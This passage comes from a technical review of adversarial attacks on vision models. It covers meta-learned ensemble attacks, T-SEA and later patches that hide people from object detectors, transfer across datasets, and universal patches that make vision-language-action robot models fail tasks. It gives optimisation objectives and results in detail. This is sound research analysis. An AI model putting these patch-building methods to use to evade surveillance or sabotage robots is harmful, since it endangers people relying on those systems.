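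Their largest gains came in targeted attacks. With DIM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, an ordinary ensemble succeeded on five held-out models 19.42% of the time on average, compared with 47.90% for the meta-learned version. But each meta-learning round requires 26 gradient computations (five inner steps against five models, plus one step against the sixth), while an ordinary step against all ten surrogates requires 10.

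For untargeted attacks, Yuan and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by giving the ordinary ensemble 40 steps and the meta-learned version 10 rounds. The table shows seconds per image and the success rate averaged over six held-out models. MIM accumulates gradients over steps, and TI-DIM adds the smoothing mentioned above to DIM.

| Basic attack | Time, ensemble | Time, meta-learning | Success, ensemble | Success, meta-learning |
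|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 17.5 | 22.5 | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| DIM | 22.2 | 23.0 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| TI-DIM | 19.1 | 21.3 | 92.1% | 94.0% |

The meta-learned version did better on every held-out model, by 0.5 to 3.9 points. It still took slightly longer in each case, and 29% longer with MIM, so the compute was not quite equal. The advantage with similar compute is consistent but small. Yuan and colleagues do not give a time-matched comparison for targeted attacks, where the gains looked much larger.

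More compute alone might not have closed the gap in targeted success. Quadrupling the ordinary DIM ensemble's steps raised its average untargeted success only from 83.8% to 85.1%. But targeted attacks are harder and might have benefited more from extra steps.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether meta-learning aligned the noise with the victims' gradients. On three held-out models, the cosine between the two was 0.07 to 0.11 for meta-learning and −0.07 to −0.10 for the ordinary ensemble, which they take as support for the linear theory. But under that theory, noise with a negative cosine should improve the victim's answers, and the ordinary ensemble fooled these same three models at least 96% of the time. The cosine therefore does not explain why these attacks succeed.

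Extra compute matters less for a universal patch because the attacker trains it only once rather than for every image. Even a gain of two points could justify tripling the training time.

### Generators, starting points and patches

The other meta-learning attacks differ in what they treat as a task. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated each image as a task. They trained a generator that takes an image and produces noise for it. In each round, they made a copy of the generator for each of 16 images and trained each copy for four steps against the same surrogate model. They then used the Reptile update rule, which moves the shared generator part of the way towards the average of the copies. The generator learns to adapt quickly to a new image, but its training doesn't include adapting to a new model.

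It nevertheless transferred well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and no information from the victims, DIM noise computed separately for each image fooled four other ImageNet classifiers 37% of the time on average. Yin and colleagues trained a generator on such noise and then tuned it to each image on the surrogate, which raised the average to 67%. With a stronger basic attack, the average rose only from 56% to 59%, and success fell on one of the four victims. The generator had learned from many images, while the ordinary attack starts afresh with each one, so the improvement may come from learning across images, which would not need meta-learning. A universal patch is already trained across images, so it might gain less.

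Yin and colleagues designed the generator mainly to save queries. Starting the query-based Square attack from its output cut the median number of queries needed to fool ResNet-18 from 26 to 1. In those tests they also adjusted the surrogate using the victim's outputs on earlier queries, so the result does not measure transfer alone. *Meta Adversarial Perturbations (2021)* takes a related approach, meta-learning a single universal noise pattern as a starting point that one more gradient step can adapt.

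*Meta-Attack* (Feng et al., 2021) applies meta-learning to physical attacks. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), it treats the problem as few-shot learning, in which a system adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. It meta-trains a generative attack model to work across both classes and victim models. The paper reports better robustness and generalisation than earlier physical attacks in four experimental settings on two standard datasets. This is the meta-learning attack closest to the problem of printed patches, but few-shot adaptation differs from strict transfer. If the generator adapts using a new victim's outputs, the attacker needs access that a transfer attack does not require.

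Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, meta-learned universal patches to defend a model. A network's weights change during training, so a patch that fools it at one step may not fool it at the next. Generating a new universal patch at every step would take too much computation, so Metzen and colleagues stored up to 1,000 patches. They took a few attack steps from one of them, trained the network on the result and updated the stored patch with Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm. The successive versions of the network thus served as a series of closely related models.

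On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training left accuracy at 2% under the strongest of four patch attacks. Training with the meta-learned patches raised it to 53%. Accuracy was 45% when Metzen and colleagues took one attack step at a time instead of five, and 50% when they replaced each stored patch completely instead of moving it part of the way. Meta-learning produced more useful patches than simpler updating here, but Metzen and colleagues measured how well the patches hardened one network, not how well they fooled an unfamiliar one.

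Later patch attacks have not clearly adopted meta-learning. AdvAD and CAAP, both from 2026, train on several models but hold none out during training. Neither these two studies nor the meta-learning work above compares a meta-learned universal patch with an ordinary ensemble patch using the same surrogates, held-out victims and compute, so the advantage of meta-learning over a plain ensemble remains unproven for patches.

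## Making a patch from a single model transfer better

An attacker may use only one surrogate, because it can be hard to find several detectors that do the same job, and training against all of them is slow. T-SEA (transfer-based self-ensemble attack), which Huang and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023, is designed to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single detector. The method randomly alters the photographs, the surrogate and the patch during training, so the patch has to work under many slightly different conditions.

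### Three ways to reduce overfitting

Huang and colleagues start from a standard bound on how well a trained model does on new data. If $\hat{R}_S(f)$ is the model's average error on $N$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\sigma$ its expected error on new examples satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(f) \le \hat{R}_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

where $c$ measures the complexity of the set of models that training could have produced. With the patch in place of $f$ and the surrogate as part of the training data, as described earlier, the attacker can tighten the bound with more images, more detectors or a simpler patch.

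The bound motivates T-SEA but does not guarantee that it works. It assumes that the training examples are independent samples of what the patch will later be used against, but altered copies of one detector are closely related to each other. In the earlier linear example, averaging over closely related detectors cannot remove features that they share and the victim lacks.

T-SEA simulates extra images by flipping, cropping and resizing the photographs, rotating them slightly and making small changes to their colours. Huang and colleagues call this augmentation "constrained" because they leave out alterations that would not occur in natural scenes.

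To imitate extra detectors, they use ShakeDrop, a technique from ordinary network training. Many networks contain residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F(z)$ to its input $z$. ShakeDrop rescales that correction at random:

$$z_{\text{out}} = z + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\,F(z)$$

Here $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. When $\beta$ is 1, the factor in brackets is 1 and the block works normally. When $\beta$ is 0, the factor is $\alpha$, so the correction is scaled to anywhere between zero and twice its normal size. In a network with 20 residual blocks and a separate draw for each, only about one pass in a million would leave every block unaltered. T-SEA draws $\beta$ again when it computes the gradient, so the gradient is often that of a slightly different network from the one that produced the loss.

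Cutout simplifies the patch. In 90% of cases, T-SEA picks a random point in the patch and covers a square around it with mid-grey. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so it hides up to 16% of the pattern. This makes the patch's effect less likely to depend on any one area.

### Tuning and regularisation

Huang and colleagues built T-SEA on Thys and colleagues' method, which they call AdvPatch, and first changed two training settings. AdvPatch can cut the learning rate sharply when the loss stops falling, which stalls training if the loss has only levelled off temporarily, so they lower the rate more steadily. They also shrink the patch during training, from 0.20 to 0.15 of the length of the person's box, so that it relies on broad patterns that remain visible when the patch appears small. According to the paper's text, this smaller patch gives better results, but according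 to a figure caption, a larger one does.

Each patch was trained for 1,000 rounds on 614 INRIA photographs and tested on 288 others with eight detectors. The table shows each detector's mAP against patches trained on YOLOv2. Without a patch, every detector's mAP is 100 by construction.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average of seven held-out detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
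| Grey control | 67.75 | 81.86 | 61.75 | 72.05 | 74.95 |
| AdvPatch | 5.66 | 43.38 | 39.27 | 41.28 | 36.46 |
| AdvPatch, new settings | 3.61 | 9.77 | 29.73 | 23.82 | 16.59 |
| T-SEA | 1.73 | 6.91 | 16.38 | 20.55 | 9.16 |

T-SEA's lead over AdvPatch is 27.3 points, of which 19.9 come from the two changes in settings and 7.4 from the three regularisers. Counting in points somewhat understates the regularisers' effect, because there was less left to remove. The new settings cut the average by 54%, and the regularisers cut the remainder by 45%. On Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector, the regularisers removed more points (13.4) than the settings did (9.5). ShakeDrop's contribution is also unclear, since YOLOv2's standard backbone has no residual blocks and Huang and colleagues do not explain what they rescaled instead.

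They tested the regularisers separately with YOLOv5 as the surrogate.

| Version | YOLOv5 | Average of seven held-out detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "E-baseline" (AdvPatch, new settings) | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| With augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Cutout helped most. However, both figures in the "E-baseline" row are identical to those for the original AdvPatch in the paper's main table. The row is probably mislabelled, in which case the total gain of 28.7 points includes the effect of the new settings. If those settings helped as much here as with YOLOv2, they alone would have lowered the average from 48.25 to about 22, and the regularisers would have added very little.

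Augmentation made the patch worse on the surrogate and better elsewhere, as we would expect if it reduced overfitting to the surrogate. ShakeDrop and cutout improved both scores. They may have reduced overfitting to the training photographs, which would also improve the surrogate's score because it is measured on new photographs, or they may have helped the optimiser find a better pattern.

A test of different optimisers is further evidence that AdvPatch was poorly tuned. Replacing Adam with BIM, a simple iterative attack, lowered AdvPatch's held-out average from 48.25 to 32.93, about as large an improvement as cutout gave. With BIM, T-SEA still did better, at 19.15, but its lead shrank from 29 points to 14.

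Cutout also helped much less in AdvAD, the two-surrogate attack by Zhu and colleagues, where removing it weakened the attack on the held-out SSD by only one point. A second surrogate may leave less overfitting for cutout to correct.

### The choice of surrogate

T-SEA beat AdvPatch with every surrogate, but the results varied widely.

| Surrogate | T-SEA on the surrogate | AdvPatch, held-out average | T-SEA, held-out average |
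|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11 | 55.90 | 42.35 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 5.13 | 51.61 | 19.29 |

Every T-SEA patch lowered its own surrogate's mAP below 6, so an attacker could not tell from that score which patch would transfer. The YOLOv3-tiny patch was the strongest on its own surrogate but the weakest on other detectors, where it did much worse than a plain AdvPatch made on Faster R-CNN. The surrogate's simplicity does not reliably predict transfer either, since the best surrogate, YOLOv2, is a fairly simple network, but the two "tiny" models were the worst.

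T-SEA's held-out averages vary more across surrogates (by 39 points) than across victims (by 25), whereas Cao and colleagues found that the victim mattered more for their own patches. When they ran T-SEA on eight other collections of photographs, its held-out averages ranged only from 45 to 56 across surrogates. Faster R-CNN, the second-best surrogate in the original test, was the worst here because it had the highest average. The ranking of surrogates evidently depends on the test photographs, the training run or both. Huang and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so some of the spread in their table may be due to chance.

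### Later methods

Cao and colleagues keep T-SEA's regularisers but change the loss. From the ten candidates with the highest person scores, they take the largest value of

$$o_j \cdot s_j \cdot \text{IoU}(b_j, b_{\max})$$

and minimise it. Here $o_j$ is the objectness score of candidate $j$, $s_j$ its "person" score, and the last factor its overlap with the largest person in the image. Attacking the overlap alone failed even on a single image, because the overlap fell only to about 0.6 and the confidence stayed high. They also pad about half of the training images to 1,920 pixels square, which makes people occupy a smaller share of the picture, as they do in driving footage. Averaged over the 56 pairings of different detectors, their patches left mAP at 42 and T-SEA's at 51.

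TriPatch, which Yan and colleagues released in April 2026, attacks several stages of the detector at once. One term in its loss lowers the average confidence of "person" candidates, and another lowers the overlap between confident candidates and the true boxes. An appearance term keeps the patch's average brightness near mid-grey, preserves some contrast and smooths the pattern. The remaining term is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. For each pair among the most confident candidates, it adds

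$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\text{IoU}(B_i, B_j) - \tau}\big)\, c_i\, c_j$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the confidences and $\tau$ is the overlap at which the detector discards a box. Yan and colleagues write that this pushes boxes either to spread out or to overlap enough to suppress each other. But the expression grows with overlap, so minimising it can only spread the boxes out or lower their confidence. Spread-out boxes are more likely to survive non-maximum suppression. The extra false boxes lower mAP without hiding anybody, which is Cao and colleagues' complaint about that metric.

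The paper contradicts itself about which detectors are the victims in its cross-detector table, so the results for YOLOv2 can be read in two ways. Either patches made on YOLOv2 reduce the mAP of all seven other detectors to between 0.08 and 1.15, or patches made on any of those seven reduce YOLOv2's mAP to that range.

An average over all pairings avoids the problem. TriPatch and T-SEA have six detectors in common, which gives 30 pairings of different models. On INRIA, TriPatch left an average mAP of 15.7 across these pairings, compared with 22.3 for T-SEA in its own paper. T-SEA was stronger on the surrogates, where it left 2.8 compared with 11.4 for TriPatch. TriPatch therefore lost much less when moved to another detector. Yan and colleagues trained TriPatch for only 25 rounds, which may partly explain this, since stopping early is a common way to limit overfitting. The two teams also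 used different image sizes, so the comparison is rough.

Yan and colleagues report that removing any of the three attack terms weakens the patch, that more training and larger patches strengthen it, and that four random seeds give similar results. They ran these tests on YOLOv5 alone, so the results don't show which terms help transfer.

Other methods vary the patch's surroundings or the surrogate model during training. *AdvSerial* trains one clothing pattern on photographs with the pattern pasted on, on rendered people in random poses and on sequences of eight consecutive rendered frames. Its loss penalises a detection more heavily the longer the person has been hidden. Lu and colleagues harden the surrogate with faint noise while training a patch against robot models.

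### Whether the comparisons are fair

New methods usually beat T-SEA in their own papers, but T-SEA often does much worse there than in its original test. Cao and colleagues ran it on INRIA with the same eight detectors, and its attack was weaker with every surrogate, leaving the average mAP of the held-out detectors 10 to 56 points higher. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, that average was 66.64 instead of 10.91. Their own patch beat this weaker T-SEA with all eight surrogates, but it would beat the originally published figures with only one, YOLOv3. A smaller pasted patch might explain part of the difference. Tuning may also have favoured the new method, since Cao and colleagues chose the padding frequency that gave the best transfer and otherwise kept T-SEA's settings.

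Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with older methods only on the surrogates. On Faster R-CNN, they list TriPatch at 28.40 and T-SEA at 31.16, but Huang and colleagues reported 3.08 for T-SEA in their original paper. By the original figures, T-SEA beats TriPatch on five of the six detectors that both papers cover. Four of the AdvPatch scores in Yan and colleagues' table match the T-SEA paper to the second decimal, but the one on Faster R-CNN is 39.41 instead of 8.62. This suggests that the table mixes published results with new runs under different conditions.

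In the *AdvSerial* tests on rendered pedestrians, the researchers avoided faulty reimplementation by using patches that the original teams had released.

| Patch made on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv2 | Success on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Grey control | 13.33% | 5.90% |
| T-SEA | 46.29% | 22.86% |
| AdvPatch | 52.57% | 25.71% |
| *AdvSerial* | 89.71% | 79.24% |

T-SEA's advantage over AdvPatch disappeared in this setting. The test puts both patches at a disadvantage because they were trained on flat photographs, whereas the *AdvSerial* pattern was trained on rendered scenes like those in the test. The result shows that T-SEA's gains depend on the viewing conditions, but it doesn't show which training method would be best if all of them used the same kind of training images.

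A fair comparison would retrain every method on the same images, with the same patch size and the same tuning effort. Shared test images would also help. Zheng, Sun and colleagues assembled 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They built the collection to compare defences, but other teams could use it to check how strong their baseline attacks should be.

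### Transformer detectors

Huang and colleagues tested only convolutional detectors. They note that augmentation and cutout would also work with transformers, but that ShakeDrop cannot be applied to them directly. Yan and colleagues did not test a transformer detector either.

Cao and colleagues tested patches from their eight older surrogates on the transformer RT-DETRv2 and on two recent YOLO models. Averaged over the surrogates, mAP was 58 on RT-DETRv2, 57 on YOLO11 and 66 on YOLOv8 with T-SEA's patches, and 50, 50 and 60 with their own. The transformer was about as easy to fool as the recent YOLO models, and the new loss improved on T-SEA on the transformer with seven of the eight surrogates. But they give no results for AdvPatch or a control patch on these three detectors, so the test does not show how much the regularisers helped or how much of the drop in mAP came from covering people.

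A patch may need different training when the surrogate is a transformer. AdvPatch improved so much after two changes in settings that poor tuning could also partly explain why the patches Bayer and colleagues made on RT-DETR were weak.

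## Changing the training data, the scene or the object

A patch may have to work in scenes unlike its training photographs, against a victim model trained on different data, or on another kind of object. Few studies vary only one of these, and many also change the victim's architecture.

### New scenes

Huang and colleagues tested their T-SEA patch in scenes unlike its training photographs. They used YOLOv5 and the INRIA pedestrian photographs to make patches, then pasted them into 1,684 COCO photographs of people in places such as sports grounds, roads and forests, and into 559 images from security cameras. The detectors stayed the same. The table gives mAP for T-SEA and for AdvPatch, an older method by Thys and colleagues.

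| Test photographs | AdvPatch on YOLOv5 | T-SEA on YOLOv5 | AdvPatch, held-out average | T-SEA, held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.39 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| COCO | 45.83 | 37.28 | 52.54 | 38.87 |
| Security cameras | 38.07 | 38.71 | 34.08 | 19.91 |

On YOLOv5, the surrogate, T-SEA's patch almost eliminated detections on INRIA but left mAP at 37 to 39 on the other two collections. Much of its success on the surrogate therefore depended on photographs like those in its training set. On the held-out detectors, T-SEA still beat AdvPatch by about 14 points in both of the other collections, although it had no advantage on YOLOv5 with the security-camera images.

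Both patches did more damage to the held-out detectors than to YOLOv5 on those images. YOLOv5 may be harder to fool, since it had the highest score of the eight detectors under a grey patch on INRIA. AdvPatch also lowered the held-out average further on the security-camera images than on INRIA, so people in that footage may be easier to hide with any patch. Huang and colleagues give no control scores for COCO or the security cameras, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage came from covering people.

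Bayer and colleagues, who did use controls, found that patches made on INRIA generally caused larger drops in mAP on COCO than on INRIA, especially for the YOLOv7 models. They conclude that the damage carries over to a different dataset. But their noise patches also did more damage on COCO, so part of the larger drop comes from covering people in more difficult photographs.

Yan and colleagues found the opposite with TriPatch, which was generally stronger on INRIA than on COCO. Differences in patch size might explain the disagreement, because a large patch leaves little to detect when a person is already partly out of view.

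Changing only the background did little to weaken the camouflage in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*. The researchers cut out their computer-rendered people and placed them in front of photographs from another collection. The patterns still lowered average precision by up to 0.51 compared with unoptimised patterns in the same colours. People in the unoptimised patterns were easier to detect than before, probably because cutting them out left a strong border around them. The attack therefore had more precision to remove.

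Wu and colleagues trained their patches on 10,000 photographs from COCO, a more varied collection than INRIA, and tested them on photographs from Pascal VOC and INRIA. The patches still greatly reduced the average precision of both versions of Faster R-CNN, and those trained against several detectors at once worked best.

The attacker's choice of training photographs may also affect transfer between models. Wu and colleagues trained one patch against YOLOv2 on INRIA instead of COCO and printed it. It worked well against that detector but transferred less well to others. INRIA is much smaller than COCO, so the patch may have overfitted to its scenes. However, this was a single patch, and the two datasets differ in content as well as size.

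A patch's success on its training photographs can also be a poor guide to its success on others. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) trained face-hiding patches on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, then swapped the collections. The researchers suggest that the clear, high-resolution faces in one collection helped its patches work on other photographs, even though optimisation had gone badly on that collection.

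### Victims trained on other data

Researchers commonly assume that an attack transfers better when the surrogate and victim have similar training data, as *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) notes. Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*. They trained detectors from the Darknet family, which includes the early YOLO models, on training sets that overlapped by different amounts or not at all. They then made attack images with one model and measured the damage to that model and to another. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary, attacks transferred better between models that shared more training data.

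The attack was targeted objectness gradient (TOG), which adds noise to the whole image. Each step changes the image $x_t$ as follows:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big[x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L^{*}(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $L^{*}$ depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to make objects vanish, for example, $L^{*}$ is the detector's ordinary loss with the correct answer set to "no objects". Every pixel value moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image $x$.

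Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, ran a larger experiment with the same attack. They used three collections of ship images. ABOships-PLUS contains mostly small and medium-sized vessels, SeaShips mostly large ones, and SMD-Plus a mixture. They trained six YOLO architectures on each collection, each pair of collections and all three together, which gave 42 models. They merged every type of vessel into one class, "maritime object", to remove differences in labels.

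Each model then attacked all 42, including itself, for 1,764 tests. The attacker perturbed the victim's validation images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make the victim detect ships that were not there. Each attack was scored by the share of the victim's clean mAP that it removed.

The table shows the average for surrogates trained on a single collection. The middle column is calculated from the averages that Manasut and colleagues report for all victims and for victims with no shared data. It includes each surrogate's attack on itself, which makes up 6 of the 144 tests in each row.

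| Surrogate's training data | Victims that share it | Victims that share none |
|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 21.9% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus | 10.3% | 7.4% |

Shared data made a large difference only for ABOships-PLUS. This is partly because models trained on ABOships-PLUS lost more under attack in general, which Manasut and colleagues attribute to small ships that blend into the background. But that probably does not explain the whole difference. Two-thirds of the victims that shared no data with the SeaShips or SMD-Plus surrogates were trained partly on ABOships-PLUS. Unless the remaining third improved under attack, those victims lost at most about 11% on average, half the average loss that ABOships-PLUS surrogates caused in victims that shared their data.

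Surrogates trained on all three collections also removed more mAP than those trained on one (11.2% compared with 9.4%). But when Manasut and colleagues considered only victims that shared no training data with the surrogate, surrogates trained on two collections were not significantly better than those trained on one. More data seems to have helped mainly because it made the surrogate more likely to have been trained on some of the same images as the victim.

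The surrogate's architecture also mattered less when the surrogate and victim shared no training data. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the best surrogates and YOLOv3-tiny the worst against victims that shared data with them. The differences were not significant against victims that shared none, but there were fewer of these tests. A ranking of surrogates based on models trained on the same data may therefore be of little use against a victim trained on something else.

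The importance of shared data varies with the task. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) tested noise attacks on medical image classifiers. For radiology and pathology, a difference in architecture weakened the attack more than a difference in training data. For ophthalmology, the two had similar effects.

None of these experiments used patches, and no patch study appears to have repeated Staff and colleagues' design. Such a study would train the same architecture on equally large datasets that overlap by, for example, 0%, 50% and 100%, then test the same patches and a grey control on every model. Shared data may matter less for patches than for faint noise, since patches can also exploit robust features.

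Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this. Most of their patches still worked on retrained copies of the surrogates, so new weights alone offered little protection. They also tested patches made using COCO on INRIA photographs, against detectors trained on COCO and others trained on Pascal VOC. The patches worked on both sets of detectors, and Wu and colleagues judged the VOC-trained ones less robust, even though these had less in common with the surrogates.

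This result is consistent with that of Staff and colleagues. COCO is much larger than VOC, and training on more data may have made detectors robust enough to outweigh the advantage that shared data gave the attacker. The two datasets are also similar, since both contain largely everyday photographs and label people as a class. The test shows that a patch can work without identical training data, but not how well it would work against a detector trained on, for example, infrared or overhead images.

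### Other classes of object

Wu and colleagues also made patches to hide people, horses and buses, then tested each on all 20 classes in Pascal VOC. The table gives average precision for six of the classes and the mean over all 20.

| Object carrying the patch | No patch | Grey control | "Person" patch | "Horse" patch | "Bus" patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
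| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Motorbike | 81.4 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 75.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 14.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a patch trained to suppress one class effectively suppresses many, but the grey control makes the evidence much weaker for two of the three patches. Covering the object with plain grey removed 57 of the 75 points on average. The "horse" patch removed only 2 points more than that, and the "bus" patch 3. The "horse" patch removed more points than grey on only 10 of the 20 classes, which did not include horses.

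The "person" patch transferred across classes. It hid objects better than the grey patch in all 20 classes, by far the most so for televisions, on which the grey patch had little effect. It also hid horses better than the "horse" patch and buses better than the "bus" patch, so for these patches the strength of the pattern mattered more than whether its training class matched the object.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the "person" patch works so widely because people appear alongside most other classes in photographs. The amount of training data might also matter, since COCO contains far more people than horses or buses and so gives the optimiser more varied examples. The loss could be another cause. A patch that attacks a two-stage detector's general objectness score should also suppress other objects, but transfer across classes would be more surprising for a patch that attacks only a one-stage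 detector's "person" score. Wu and colleagues do not say which detector they used for the class comparison.

### Products trained on private data

Most cross-model tables compare models trained on the same public data. But a manufacturer may train its detector on footage from its own cameras, with its own list of classes. If shared training data helps patches transfer, as it did for the noise that Staff and colleagues tested, the public tables overstate how well a patch would transfer to that manufacturer's detector.

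In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) designed targeted attacks for cases in which the two models may share neither training data nor labels, which they treat as a separate problem from the standard black-box test. They first build a table matching the surrogate's classes to the victim's, because the attacker cannot optimise for a label that the surrogate lacks. Hiding a person should suffer less from such a mismatch, since the attacker only has to suppress a detection, not produce a chosen label.

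Experiments that try to imitate private data still tend to leave the surrogate and victim models with something in common. Manasut and colleagues assumed that the defender would use a popular architecture and some public maritime data. They also fine-tuned COCO-pretrained models on ship images, so even their victims with "no shared data" shared COCO with the surrogates. A product trained entirely on private images might be harder to attack than those results suggest.

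However, many companies also start from public weights, because this takes less data and computation than training from scratch. In the medical-imaging experiments, noise attacks on ophthalmology and radiology classifiers transferred better between pre-trained models than between models trained from random weights. Keeping training images private may therefore protect a model less than it seems to. An attacker who guesses which public model a company started from could use it as a surrogate without seeing any of the company's data.

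## Patches against vision-language models and robots

Many vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text, start from public weights of the kind just described. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An image encoder divides the picture into small tiles, turns each tile into a vector and converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the prompt. A vision-language-action model begins the same way but outputs robot movements instead of text.

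Developers of vision-language models usually reuse an image encoder from an earlier project. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with their captions. OpenVLA, an open robot model, combines features from two other encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

This reuse could help an attacker. If the surrogate and the victim contain the same encoder and neither builder changed its weights, a patch shifts the features in both models by the same amount. In Lu and colleagues' inequality, given earlier, $A$ would be the identity matrix and $\varepsilon_E$ would be zero. The attacker would in effect have white-box access to the victim's encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder makes the match approximate, and two language models may also react differently to the same damaged features.

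Xu and colleagues made universal patches using only the encoder's weights. Their loss pushes the patched image's features away from the clean image's and disturbs their similarity to the words of the instruction. The patches raised the failure rates of several robot models in simulation. However, the attacker needs the victim's own encoder, so the result does not show whether the patches work against an encoder the attacker doesn't have.

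### A patch made on OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues made universal patches on OpenVLA-7B and tried them on other robot models. Each patch measured 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 pixel image, or 5% of the area. The core of their objective is

$$J_{\text{feat}} = \|\Delta z\|_1 + \lambda\, L_{\text{con}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the encoder's features. The first term rewards a large change. The second rewards a change of direction, by lowering the cosine similarity between the patched and clean features. Two further terms draw the language model's attention to the patch and move the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from the actual instruction.

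Lu and colleagues also harden the surrogate during training. They cite research on classifiers in which noise perturbations transferred better when the surrogate had some adversarial training. Training a large robot model that way would cost too much, so they imitate it by adding faint noise $\sigma$ to the image:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(A(p,\,x+\sigma^{*},\,l,\,t))\big], \qquad \sigma^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\sigma\|_\infty \le 2/255} J_{\text{feat}}(A(p,\,x+\sigma,\,l,\,t))$$

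Here $J$ is the full objective with all four terms. For each batch, training first holds the patch fixed and takes eight steps that adjust the noise to cancel the patch's effect. It then holds the noise fixed and takes 50 steps that strengthen the patch, so the patch has to work on images altered to counteract it.

They tested the patches in LIBERO, a robot simulator with four suites of ten tasks each, and ran each task ten times. The table gives the share of tasks completed, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

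| Robot model | No patch | Patch made with simulated footage | Patch made with real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B (white-box) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

Lu and colleagues call the last column the "physical" setting, referring to the footage on which they trained the surrogate and the patch. The scores in both settings evidently come from the same simulator, since the figures without a patch are identical. The team also tested patches on a real robot, which failed every run of three tasks, each repeated three times. They report neither a success rate without the patch nor a control patch for that trial, so it does not measure how much the adversarial patches contributed to the failures.

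The hardening step contributed little. Removing it raised the success rate of OpenVLA-oft in the "physical" setting from 61.50% to 62.25%, but an average over 400 runs could vary by about five points by chance. Stronger noise in the hardening step brought the rate down to 58.00% at the lowest. Removing $J_{\text{feat}}$ raised the rate to 85.75%, so most of the transfer came from displacing the encoder's features.

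### How different the victims were

OpenVLA-oft and OpenVLA-oft-w are versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a newer recipe. The first is a set of four models, each tuned on one LIBERO suite, and the second is a single model tuned on all four. The large drops therefore came from transfer between closely related models. π0 has a different backbone, training data and way of producing actions, and it lost only 6 to 8.5 points. Six older patches left π0 at about 90% on average, so the new method's advantage over them on π0 was 4 to 7 points.

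Shared fine-tuning data also seems to have helped the patches transfer. Lu and colleagues made the simulated-footage patches on a copy of OpenVLA tuned on the Long suite. Four of the six older patches cut the success rate to 3% or 4% on the OpenVLA-oft model tuned on Long, but it stayed between 57% and 95% on the models tuned on other suites. When the same four methods used a surrogate trained on real footage, the success rate on Long stayed between 80% and 90%. The two surrogates differed in more than their exposure to the Long tasks, but the results fit the earlier evidence that noise transfers better between models with common training data.

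A newer experiment makes the weak result on π0 look less conclusive. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places a 25-centimetre square patch on the simulated table, under the object the robot has to move. It optimises the patch on a model called FastWAM to change the last internal features before the action output, a much later stage than the encoder. A random pattern in the same place lowered FastWAM's success rate from 95.50% to 62.25%.

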